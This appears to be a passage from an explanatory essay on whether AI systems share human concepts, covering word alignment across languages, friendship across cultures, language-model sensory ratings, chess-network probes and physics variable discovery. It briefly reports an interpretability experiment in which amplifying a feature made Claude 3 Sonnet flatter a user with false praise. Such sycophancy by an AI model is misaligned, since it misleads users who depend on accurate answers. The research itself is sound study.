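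Thompson and colleagues suggest that numbers and family terms align well because they form tightly organised systems. Once a language has words for generations and for male and female relatives, "aunt" has few possible meanings. Likewise, "five" and "ten" have nearly the same relationship in any language that counts in tens. Friendship doesn't belong to a comparable system, which may affect its alignment more than its being abstract does.

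This is good evidence against a simple divide between physical and abstract concepts, but it isn't evidence that people disagree about water. The score measures which words a word tends to appear with, and "water" can appear in articles about irrigation in one language and about ice hockey in another while referring to the same liquid in both. The scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with people's ratings of how well 201 Dutch and English words translate each other, so they capture part of what people mean by "the same meaning" but miss a good deal of it.

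Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) got the opposite result on concreteness in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*. They sorted 10,000 words into ten groups, from most abstract to most concrete, and compared the words' meanings across the Wikipedias of 35 languages. Meanings were more similar across languages in the more concrete groups, with a correlation of 0.82. They found nearly the same pattern (0.78) in English essays by 38,500 people with different native languages, which required no translation. Both correlations are based on ten group averages, so they are weak evidence of how well concreteness predicts the alignment of any single word.

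The two studies partly disagree for the same reason that global and local scores disagree about neural networks. Thompson and colleagues looked only at each word's 100 nearest neighbours, while Lewis and colleagues compared every word with every other. Lewis and colleagues also used far more words and drew them from the whole vocabulary instead of from 21 chosen subjects. They found that languages mostly agree within a cluster of related words, such as "earth" and "sun", but differ more on how the clusters relate, such as how close astronomy is to religion.

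Culture affects both concrete and abstract words. In both studies, words had more similar meanings in languages spoken closer together. This was true even of most of the 22 very basic words that Lewis and colleagues checked, including "water" and "sun". Thompson and colleagues found that cultural similarity best predicted how closely meanings aligned for words about food and drink, and had no clear effect on emotion words. This is the opposite of what we would expect if culture mainly shaped our inner lives.

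Brain scans suggest that English and Mandarin speakers also represent abstract concepts in partly similar ways. *Similarities and differences in the neural representations of abstract concepts* (2022) identified a dimension for social content in both groups. The concepts' positions on this dimension correlated at 0.42 between the languages, so the groups organised the concepts in related but clearly different ways.

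### What counts as a friend in different places

The anthropologist Daniel Hruschka spent a decade studying friendship across cultures, and SPSP, a society of social psychologists, reports that he looked carefully at records of 60 societies. He found again and again that friendship involved help. ASU News' *Anthropologist examines friendship across cultures* (2011) quotes him saying that what defines friendship in these settings "is how friends provide help".

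Several features of friendship that seem essential in the West are optional elsewhere. In *That's What Friends are For*, a review of Hruschka's book, Gray and Escasa (2011) note that friends don't confide in each other in every society and don't always choose each other. In some societies, people arrange friendships for others or inherit them from their parents. Lunda farmers in Zambia seal some friendships with a blood brotherhood ritual. Lending money to a friend is admired in some places and avoided in others.

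Hruschka also found that friends are less likely than other people to keep their favours in balance. An AI that learned to detect friendship by checking whether two people's favours balance might therefore mistake careful business partners for friends. It might also miss Ana's friendship with Ben, whom she has driven to hospital six times without ever thinking about what he owes her.

Hruschka started with a Western definition of friendship when he searched the records. That makes the differences he found more convincing, but he could have missed relationships that people elsewhere would call friendship and Westerners wouldn't.

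*What Are Friends for in Russia Versus Canada?* (2021) tried to avoid this by mapping how people in each country arrange their close relationships, using several samples of 89 to 232 people. Trust and help in hard times were defining features of friendship in Russia, but less clearly so in Canada. Ideas of friendship may differ more between other countries. *Friendships are more group‐oriented in the United Kingdom than in Japan* (2026) points out that Western definitions assume friends are equals, while people in India may call a friend "big sister" or "little brother", which suggests a ranking. According to *Friendship Importance Around the World* (2021), Americans tend to have more friends than Ghanaians, who are more cautious about friends.

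Some surveys find much more agreement. *Preferences for Closeness and Endurance in Friendship* (2025) asked 6,224 people in 12 countries what kinds of friendship they wanted. Most wanted both close and casual friends, but more close ones, and the results were generally consistent across cultures. But each person answered using their own idea of a friend, so a Russian and a Canadian could both want mostly close friends and mean quite different things by "friend".

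People therefore seem to agree that friendship involves helping someone without keeping count, but which relationships they call friendships depends on where they live. An AI could learn both the shared idea and how people in a particular place apply it. No single way of applying it would match everyone's, so whoever tests the AI has to decide whose friendships it should recognise.

### Where language models match people's ratings

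Xu and colleagues give the most direct comparison of sensory and non-sensory features. They asked four language models to rate words on 18 scales that psychologists had already used with people. Seven scales measured non-sensory features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, how large the thing is and how easy it is to imagine. Six measured how much people experience the thing through a particular sense, including the sense of what is happening inside the body. The last five measured how much people experience it by moving a particular part of the body, such as the hand or foot.

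The researchers then asked whether a model agreed with an individual person as well as another person would. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no credible evidence that the model did worse.

| Model | Non-sensory scales (of 7) | Sensory scales (of 6) | Movement scales (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text only) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 (text and images) | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM (text only) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
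| Gemini (text and images) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In total, the models matched people in 16 of 28 non-sensory comparisons, 4 of 24 sensory ones and 2 of 20 for movement. The sensory and movement scales had far fewer pairs of people to compare. Having fewer pairs should have made a shortfall harder to detect, so it can't explain why the models did worse on those scales.

The models were especially good at judging whether a word is positive or negative. GPT-4's average ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with people's, and GPT-3.5, which had never processed an image, reached 0.90. GPT-4's correlation was lower for ratings of how strongly a word relates to touch (0.76) and to the hands and arms (0.66).

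The scales divide the features of a word, not the words themselves, so this result doesn't reverse the claim that physical concepts match and abstract ones don't. The researchers also sorted the words by concreteness, in groups of 100, and found no credible evidence that concreteness affected how well the models matched people overall. For both "justice" and "flower", the models were better at judging how pleasant people find it than how much people experience it with their feet.

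The sensory scales measure people's experience of a thing, which is different from what people usually mean by a physical concept. A chemist could know everything about diamond's crystal lattice without knowing how much people experience diamond by touching it. None of the 18 scales covers what a thing is made of or what it will scratch. A language model could do badly on the touch scale and still have a good concept of carbon bonded in a diamond lattice, because it can learn that from chemistry books.

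The wording of the questions also limits what the results show. When the researchers asked the models how much they experienced something, the models replied that they had no bodies, so the researchers asked how much human beings experience it instead. The results therefore show what information a model has about people's reactions, but not whether the model has anything like those reactions itself.

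#### Do images close the gap?

Two of the models, GPT-4 and Gemini, had learned from images as well as text. Xu and colleagues measured how strongly people's ratings on each scale correlate with their ratings for vision, and found that these two models had improved most on the scales closest to vision. A scale's closeness to vision explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM. The improvement extended to scales such as touch and ease of imagining, perhaps because someone who can see that a surface is jagged has a good idea of how it would feel.

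GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, though, and the companies had published too little for outsiders to separate the effect of images. Xu and colleagues also mention that DeepSeek-V3, which learned from text alone, did about as well as GPT-4, so a stronger model can apparently make much of the same progress without images.

The four main models all date from 2023, and the gap may not be permanent. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) describes a later study in which further training on some of the human sensory ratings substantially improved models' ratings. That would make a model more useful to psychologists, but the same improvement would occur if the model had only learned how people fill in this questionnaire.

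### Does a matching rating mean a matching concept?

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) found that language models rated abstract words much as people do on the kinds of experience that give a word its meaning. But when the models generated words themselves, they didn't draw on those kinds of experience in the same way as people. For instance, a model might rate "loyalty" as highly social, as people do, but respond to the word with synonyms, whereas a person would think of a friend who stayed.

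*The Grounding Gap* also found internal features for social and sensorimotor content. So the models contain this information, and they differ from people partly in when they use it. The same was true of object sorting, where a model agreed with people far more often if it reasoned before answering.

Altering some features for emotional and social content changes what a model writes. When OpenAI researchers manually set the value of the sentiment neuron in the Amazon-review network, the network wrote positive or negative reviews to match. Anthropic researchers amplified a feature for sycophantic praise in Claude 3 Sonnet. The model then lavishly complimented a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses", whereas the unaltered model had pointed out that the phrase already existed.

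These experiments show that a model's behaviour can depend on a social concept much as it depends on the concept of a bridge, but not that the model's concept covers the same cases as people's. A feature for praise could respond to any warm language, including sincere thanks, and still produce flattery when amplified. The probes for harmful requests that Tsatsos tested come closest to a moral concept, but they partly responded to how a request sounds.

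### Broad categories and fine distinctions

Agreement between AI systems and people on the average word could hide disagreement about which examples are typical. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and they probably consider an old confidant a more typical friend than a pleasant colleague.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) treats this as a trade-off between compression and meaning. Someone who hears about a large brown Labrador barking near a playground may remember only a big scary dog near some children. The shorter version is easier to store and keeps what matters for deciding whether to go there, but it loses the breed.

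Suppose Ana knows 32 people and sorts them into four equal groups: friends, relatives, colleagues and neighbours. Identifying one person takes five bits of information, while identifying only the group takes two. Keeping only the group saves three bits but loses the differences among her eight friends, such as which one she would call at three in the morning. An AI that kept only the groups could identify Ana's friends but not which friendships matter most to her.

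*From Tokens to Thoughts* compared language models' embeddings with classic human data on categories and found that the models' broad categories matched people's fairly well. The embeddings captured much less about which members of a category people find typical, and they compressed information more aggressively than people do. The paper describes its measures as a proxy that doesn't cover everything people do with concepts. Embeddings also leave out anything a model works out later from context, which provides most of the evidence about friendship. The result is still consistent with the ratings, since a model can learn that "friend" is a warm, social word without learning how people rank their friends.

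Image networks had roughly the opposite problem. They could tell apart things from different categories, but they put lizards near fruit. So how finely a system sorts both physical and social concepts depends partly on what it learned from.

### The claim depends on the learner

AI systems that learn about matter but not people best fit the claim that physical concepts match and abstract ones don't. Models trained on the positions of atoms agree fairly well about familiar materials, but nothing in their data would help them form a concept of friendship. The same is presumably true of an AI trained only on physics simulations.

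Language models mostly do learn social concepts such as friendship and justice. They have read a huge amount about them, and they predict people's emotional reactions to such words about as well as another person would. They also learn facts that people write down about physical things, such as what diamonds are made of, but they learn less of what people know through their bodies and rarely describe. Adding images probably helps with some of that, but not with how heavy a stone feels in the hand.

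Image and video models fall somewhere in between. They can learn that objects persist and that diamonds glitter. They could also learn the visible side of friendship, such as who sits next to whom, but two colleagues who share a desk would look much like two friends.

Whether an AI learns a human concept therefore seems to depend more on what the AI has to predict than on whether the concept is physical or abstract. A language model's concept of friendship should then be close to the one in the text it was trained on, and much of that text may come from places where friends choose and confide in each other. Even if the model matches most human ratings of the word "friend", it could be asked whether two people whose parents arranged their friendship are really friends and give an answer that the two people would reject.

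## Does the match last as AI systems become more capable?

Most comparisons between people and AI systems use everyday objects and words, which people know well. An AI that is better than people at something may need concepts that people lack. In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, evhub (2019) describes a conjecture by Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, about how easily people can understand a model's concepts as it becomes more powerful:

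1. Very simple models are easy to understand. Linear regression, for example, predicts with a weighted sum, and anyone can look up the weights.
2. Somewhat larger models are confusing, because they are too small to hold the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes.
3. Near human ability, the concepts become clearer. Olah found the image network InceptionV1 easier to understand than AlexNet, which is older and weaker.
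4. Beyond human ability, the concepts stay clear but become "quite alien".

A small network might sort stones by a confused mix of shininess and background, and a better one by something close to "diamond". A far more capable one might divide up forms of carbon in ways that no chemist has thought of. Olah had examples of the match with human concepts improving as networks became more capable, but his claim that it would later get worse was a guess. evhub suggested that this decline might disappear if people had AI systems to help them understand the concepts.

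In *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, McDougall (2021) used the conjecture to distinguish weak versions of the hypothesis from strong ones. Any rise would support the hypothesis to some extent, since it would mean that models improve as their concepts become more human. Under a very strong version, there would be no fall, because human concepts would already be about as good as concepts get. McDougall thought this unlikely, especially for tasks where people have little experience to draw on. Wentworth commented that people should still be able to use an AI's unfamiliar concepts, at least until its hardware is so large that some concepts no longer fit in a human brain.

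### More than one route to human ability

One critic objected that the conjecture treats concepts as points on a line, so that any AI improving from below human level to above it has to pass through human concepts. But concepts can differ in many ways at once, and very different ones may be equally useful.

Suppose that predicting a gemstone's price depends on two settings, how much weight to give hardness and how much to give clarity. The best settings are (3, 3), and predictions get worse with distance from that point. People use (3, 2), which is 1 away. An AI that starts at (0, 3) and improves to (2, 3) is then as accurate as people, but its settings are about 1.4 away from theirs. It can keep improving until it reaches (3, 3) without ever using the human settings.

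The same example shows a limit on how different the AI can become from people. At (3, 3), it is a distance of 1 from people, which is also how far people are from the best settings. So if a concept has one best version, an AI that finds it will differ from us only as much as our version differs from the best one. For diamond as chemists define it, that difference is probably small. If a concept has several equally good versions, as friendship may, this limit doesn't apply.

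A defender of the conjecture replied that the world mostly determines which concepts are useful, so even aliens would notice trees. On this view, the strange concepts inside image networks are bad concepts that are good enough for a narrow test. The critic answered that small children should then have similarly bad concepts. There is a little evidence that they do, since Wang and Varma found that two image networks struggled with much the same kinds of geometry puzzle as children aged 3 to 6. The critic added that a system could have some concepts below human level, some at it and some beyond it, which would make the whole system hard to understand at any level of ability.

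### Human chess concepts, layer by layer

Chess is a good place to look for a decline in the match between human and AI concepts, because programs have been better than people for decades and players have names for many strategic ideas. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a transformer with 270 million parameters. It plays at grandmaster strength (rated 2,750) without searching through possible continuations.

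Lomasov and colleagues used chess positions that experts had labelled with six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (strong squares from which enemy pawns can't easily drive a knight away). They trained probes to detect each concept at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18. The best probes reached about 85% accuracy in the early layers, but accuracy typically fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. They concluded that the network uses human-like concepts in its early layers and moves towards alien ones in later layers, which they think are better for playing chess.

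They also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces so memorised openings are useless. Experts labelled 240 new positions, 40 for each concept. The table gives the results for the most accurate kind of probe, trained only on standard chess.

| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 11.1 |
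| Advancing the kingside pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 8.8 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 11.2 |
| Advancing the queenside pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 6.8 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.2% | 7.1 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 4.3 |

The paper's summary gives the drop as 10–20%, but its detailed results show a smaller one, ranging from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three kinds of probe and averaging 7.6. Lomasov and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the network memorised patterns instead of understanding principles. The network's play does fall to near amateur level in Chess960. But the probes could still detect the concepts fairly well, so the network may have more trouble using them in unfamiliar positions than recognising them.

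The decline in the later layers also has a simpler explanation. Two of the three kinds of probe read only the activations for the token that represents the chosen move. By the end of the network, those activations mainly have to represent how good the move is, which they can do without the reasons for it. Likewise, a network that prices jewellery might detect a diamond early on, use that to work out the price, and keep only the price, which is also a human concept, in its last layer.

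The third kind of probe read every token and also did worse in later layers. But even on standard chess it averaged only 57–67%, well below the probes that read fewer tokens, so it must have missed available information. It used a crude method, combining all 79 tokens with a single set of weights.

A deeper layer also isn't a more capable system, because it relies on the earlier layers to choose a good move. Human concepts may therefore be a necessary step towards grandmaster play. Researchers could test this by removing a concept at layer 5 and checking whether the moves get worse. To test Olah's conjecture, they would need to compare a series of increasingly strong networks.

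### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program stronger than any human player, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for human concepts inside it. They found a direction for each concept and tested whether positions with the concept scored higher on it than positions without. For strategic themes, positions with the concept scored higher in 92% of new comparisons at the end of the network's main body, and in 90% in the part that chooses moves. For the presence of particular pieces, the figure was 99% in both places.

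The strategic themes came from the same collection of positions that Lomasov and colleagues used, but they were easy to detect close to the output. One likely reason is that Schut and colleagues used 16,384 activations covering the whole board, whereas most of Lomasov and colleagues' probes used 1,024 activations from a single token. With few training examples, pieces were harder to detect in the part of AlphaZero that estimates who is winning. Schut and colleagues suggest that this part compresses the position heavily and might merge bishops and knights into "light pieces". This supports the plainer explanation of Lomasov and colleagues' results.

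AlphaZero also uses some of these concepts. Amplifying the direction for a strategic theme could improve its moves in puzzles on that theme. So reinforcement learning alone produced usable versions of human concepts, though in a game whose rules people invented.

Schut and colleagues then searched for concepts that people don't have. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it considered and rejected, and looked for a direction v that solves this problem:

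minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at step t of the chosen line and a rejected one, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries. Keeping this sum small makes most entries zero. The direction v represents something that the chosen line has more of than the rejected one at every step. Reversing the inequality finds things that AlphaZero avoids.

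Most of the directions were of little use, because they represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The researchers filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether it chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** They kept a direction only if patterns of activation from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than patterns from top human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

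Finally, four grandmasters, all rated above 2,600, tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the black king's position enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. Provoking pawns is an old idea, but the grandmasters described some of AlphaZero's plans as new or unnatural. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position. It doesn't follow human rules of thumb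 such as getting the king to safety early.

The results suggest that people can learn an AI's unfamiliar concepts, but the test was small, with 52 puzzles before and 52 after. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so the players may have learned to expect surprising moves in general. The first filter also kept only concepts that another network could learn, so the concepts that passed are a poor guide to how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

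### Does reinforcement learning change concepts learned from text?

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model first learns its concepts from human writing. Developers may then train it heavily with reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming. If the reward depends only on whether the program works, nothing directly keeps the model's concepts close to those in the text. But the model still has to understand instructions written by people.

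Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests kept working after further training, which is indirect evidence that concepts can survive it. But that training taught the models to imitate another model's answers, which is gentler than long reinforcement learning. Prasad and colleagues did use reinforcement learning, but their reward probes were applied to a frozen copy of the original model, so their results don't show how much the trained model's own concepts changed.

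Whether heavy reinforcement learning makes a language model's concepts less like human ones remains an open question. Researchers could test this by applying the same probes before, during and after that training. If the old probes fail and simple new ones don't work either, the concept may be gone or may have become part of a less familiar one. Before drawing that conclusion, researchers would need to probe more than the last layer or the last token, for the same reasons as in chess.

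### A pendulum described in unfamiliar terms

Physics offers a clearer case of concepts that work but people don't recognise. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) gave a network videos of nine moving systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a fire. Each frame contains 49,152 numbers, but two numbers, the angle and how fast it is changing, are enough to describe a swinging pendulum.

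Their method first trains a network to predict the next frames. It then estimates how many independent quantities the network's activations contain, and trains a second network to compress the activations into that many variables. The method does not favour the variables used in physics textbooks.

A double pendulum, which has a second arm hanging from the first, takes four variables to describe. Columbia Engineering (2022) reports that the program estimated 4.7. Two of the four variables it then found roughly matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with speeds, energies and various combinations, but found no good match. Each time they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but different ones.

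This is weaker evidence against natural abstractions than it first appears, because the familiar quantities could still be recovered from the program's variables. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to translate those variables into the usual ones, and it recovered each arm's angle to within about 10° on average, though speeds were less accurate. The program's variables held roughly the same information as a physicist's, but in a form that nobody could read directly. The natural latents theorem allows this, as it allowed Bob's encrypted list of dice rolls.

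Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2024), in *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, made the variables much more recognisable by also training the system to produce variables that were easy to predict from one moment to the next and that changed smoothly. The older method's variables often jumped while the pendulum swung smoothly.

For the double pendulum, the new variables shared hardly any more information with the human variables, the angles and speeds, than the old ones did (1.39 against 1.35 on the researchers' measure). The new variables still weren't the angles and speeds, but simple formulas based on those quantities described them far better than they had described the old ones, with the average squared error falling from 0.26 to 0.007.

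Zhang and colleagues chose smoothness because the quantities that physicists use tend to be smooth, so their result isn't independent evidence that any learner would find those quantities. The result fits the convergent abstraction hypothesis better, since changing the pressures on the learner changed its concepts. An AI could similarly represent everything about a stone's carbon lattice and still have no single variable for "diamond", unless something in its training favoured one.

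### Training an AI on the knowledge of 1911

Researchers can't use most AI systems to test whether a machine would find modern scientific concepts by itself, because the training data already includes those concepts. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on what people knew in 1911. Researchers would then see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915.

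Early attempts at similar tests mostly failed, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on texts from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of experiments that had puzzled physicists. When told how light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it usually only imitated the language of old physics books. Another team ended its training texts at 1930, but some documents were misdated, and the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

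These failures don't show much about the strongest current models, which learn from far more text than survives from before 1911. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, gives a more general reason for doubt. Einstein had very little data that required a new theory of gravity, so general relativity can't have come from compressing observations. Zahavy thinks language models could derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but couldn't come up with the assumptions. This also challenges the natural abstraction hypothesis, which relies heavily on compression to explain why learners share concepts.

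Zahavy's claim that language models are structurally incapable of this seems too strong. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. 张 quotes the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan as calling this real conceptual progress, because the AI introduced some small new abstractions. It also combined ideas already in the literature. People could follow the result, so they could evidently understand the new abstractions too.

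The 1911 test would suit diamond well. Chemists already knew that diamond was carbon, but its crystal structure was unknown until 1913, when William and Lawrence Bragg worked it out using X-rays. Researchers could give the model the Braggs' measurements and see whether it infers that each atom has four neighbours. If it found a different description that predicted the measurements equally well, that would be evidence against a single natural concept. The model would have learned older concepts such as "atom" and "crystal" from people, so the test could show only whether it finds the next concept from the same starting point as people did.

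### Options that human concepts don't cover

Even if an AI has all of our concepts, it might be able to do things that those concepts don't cover, which could cause trouble. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer illustrates this by imagining that ants had somehow made people serve them. He assumes that people do what the ants want, by the ants' own concepts, and asks how well that would go.

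In one story, people build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters, but never study disease, because ants have no concept of it. When an infection arrives, the colonies die. In another, people may study anything but may only take actions that ants could recognise. They steer infected ants away from the nest, but can't use an antifungal. If people can act on everything they know, they might farm anteaters for the satisfaction of killing them, which the ants couldn't have foreseen or even understood afterwards.

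Conitzer also imagines people treating some of the ants' concepts as sacred. They fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect the ants but never take an ant to another planet, because that would violate the concept of the Ant Hill. In his last story, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. He doubts that this question has an answer, because an ant that understood physics would be a very different creature.

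The grandmasters are in a much better position than the ants. They needed AlphaZero's help to find its plans, but could often understand the purpose of those plans afterwards. Conitzer accepts that future AI might similarly have ideas that a talented person could just about grasp after a lifetime of study. He doubts it, partly because people still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century. But people can use quantum physics very well without that intuition, so they can work with some ideas that are hard to picture.

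For a machine guarding a diamond, "safe" is the concept most likely to stop matching the human one. People and the machine could agree on the position of every carbon atom but not on whether a strange new way of storing the diamond counts as keeping it safe. The machine could use only plans that people understand, as in the story of the antifungal. That would avoid many unwelcome surprises, but the diamond might be lost to a danger that only a plan people don't understand could have prevented.
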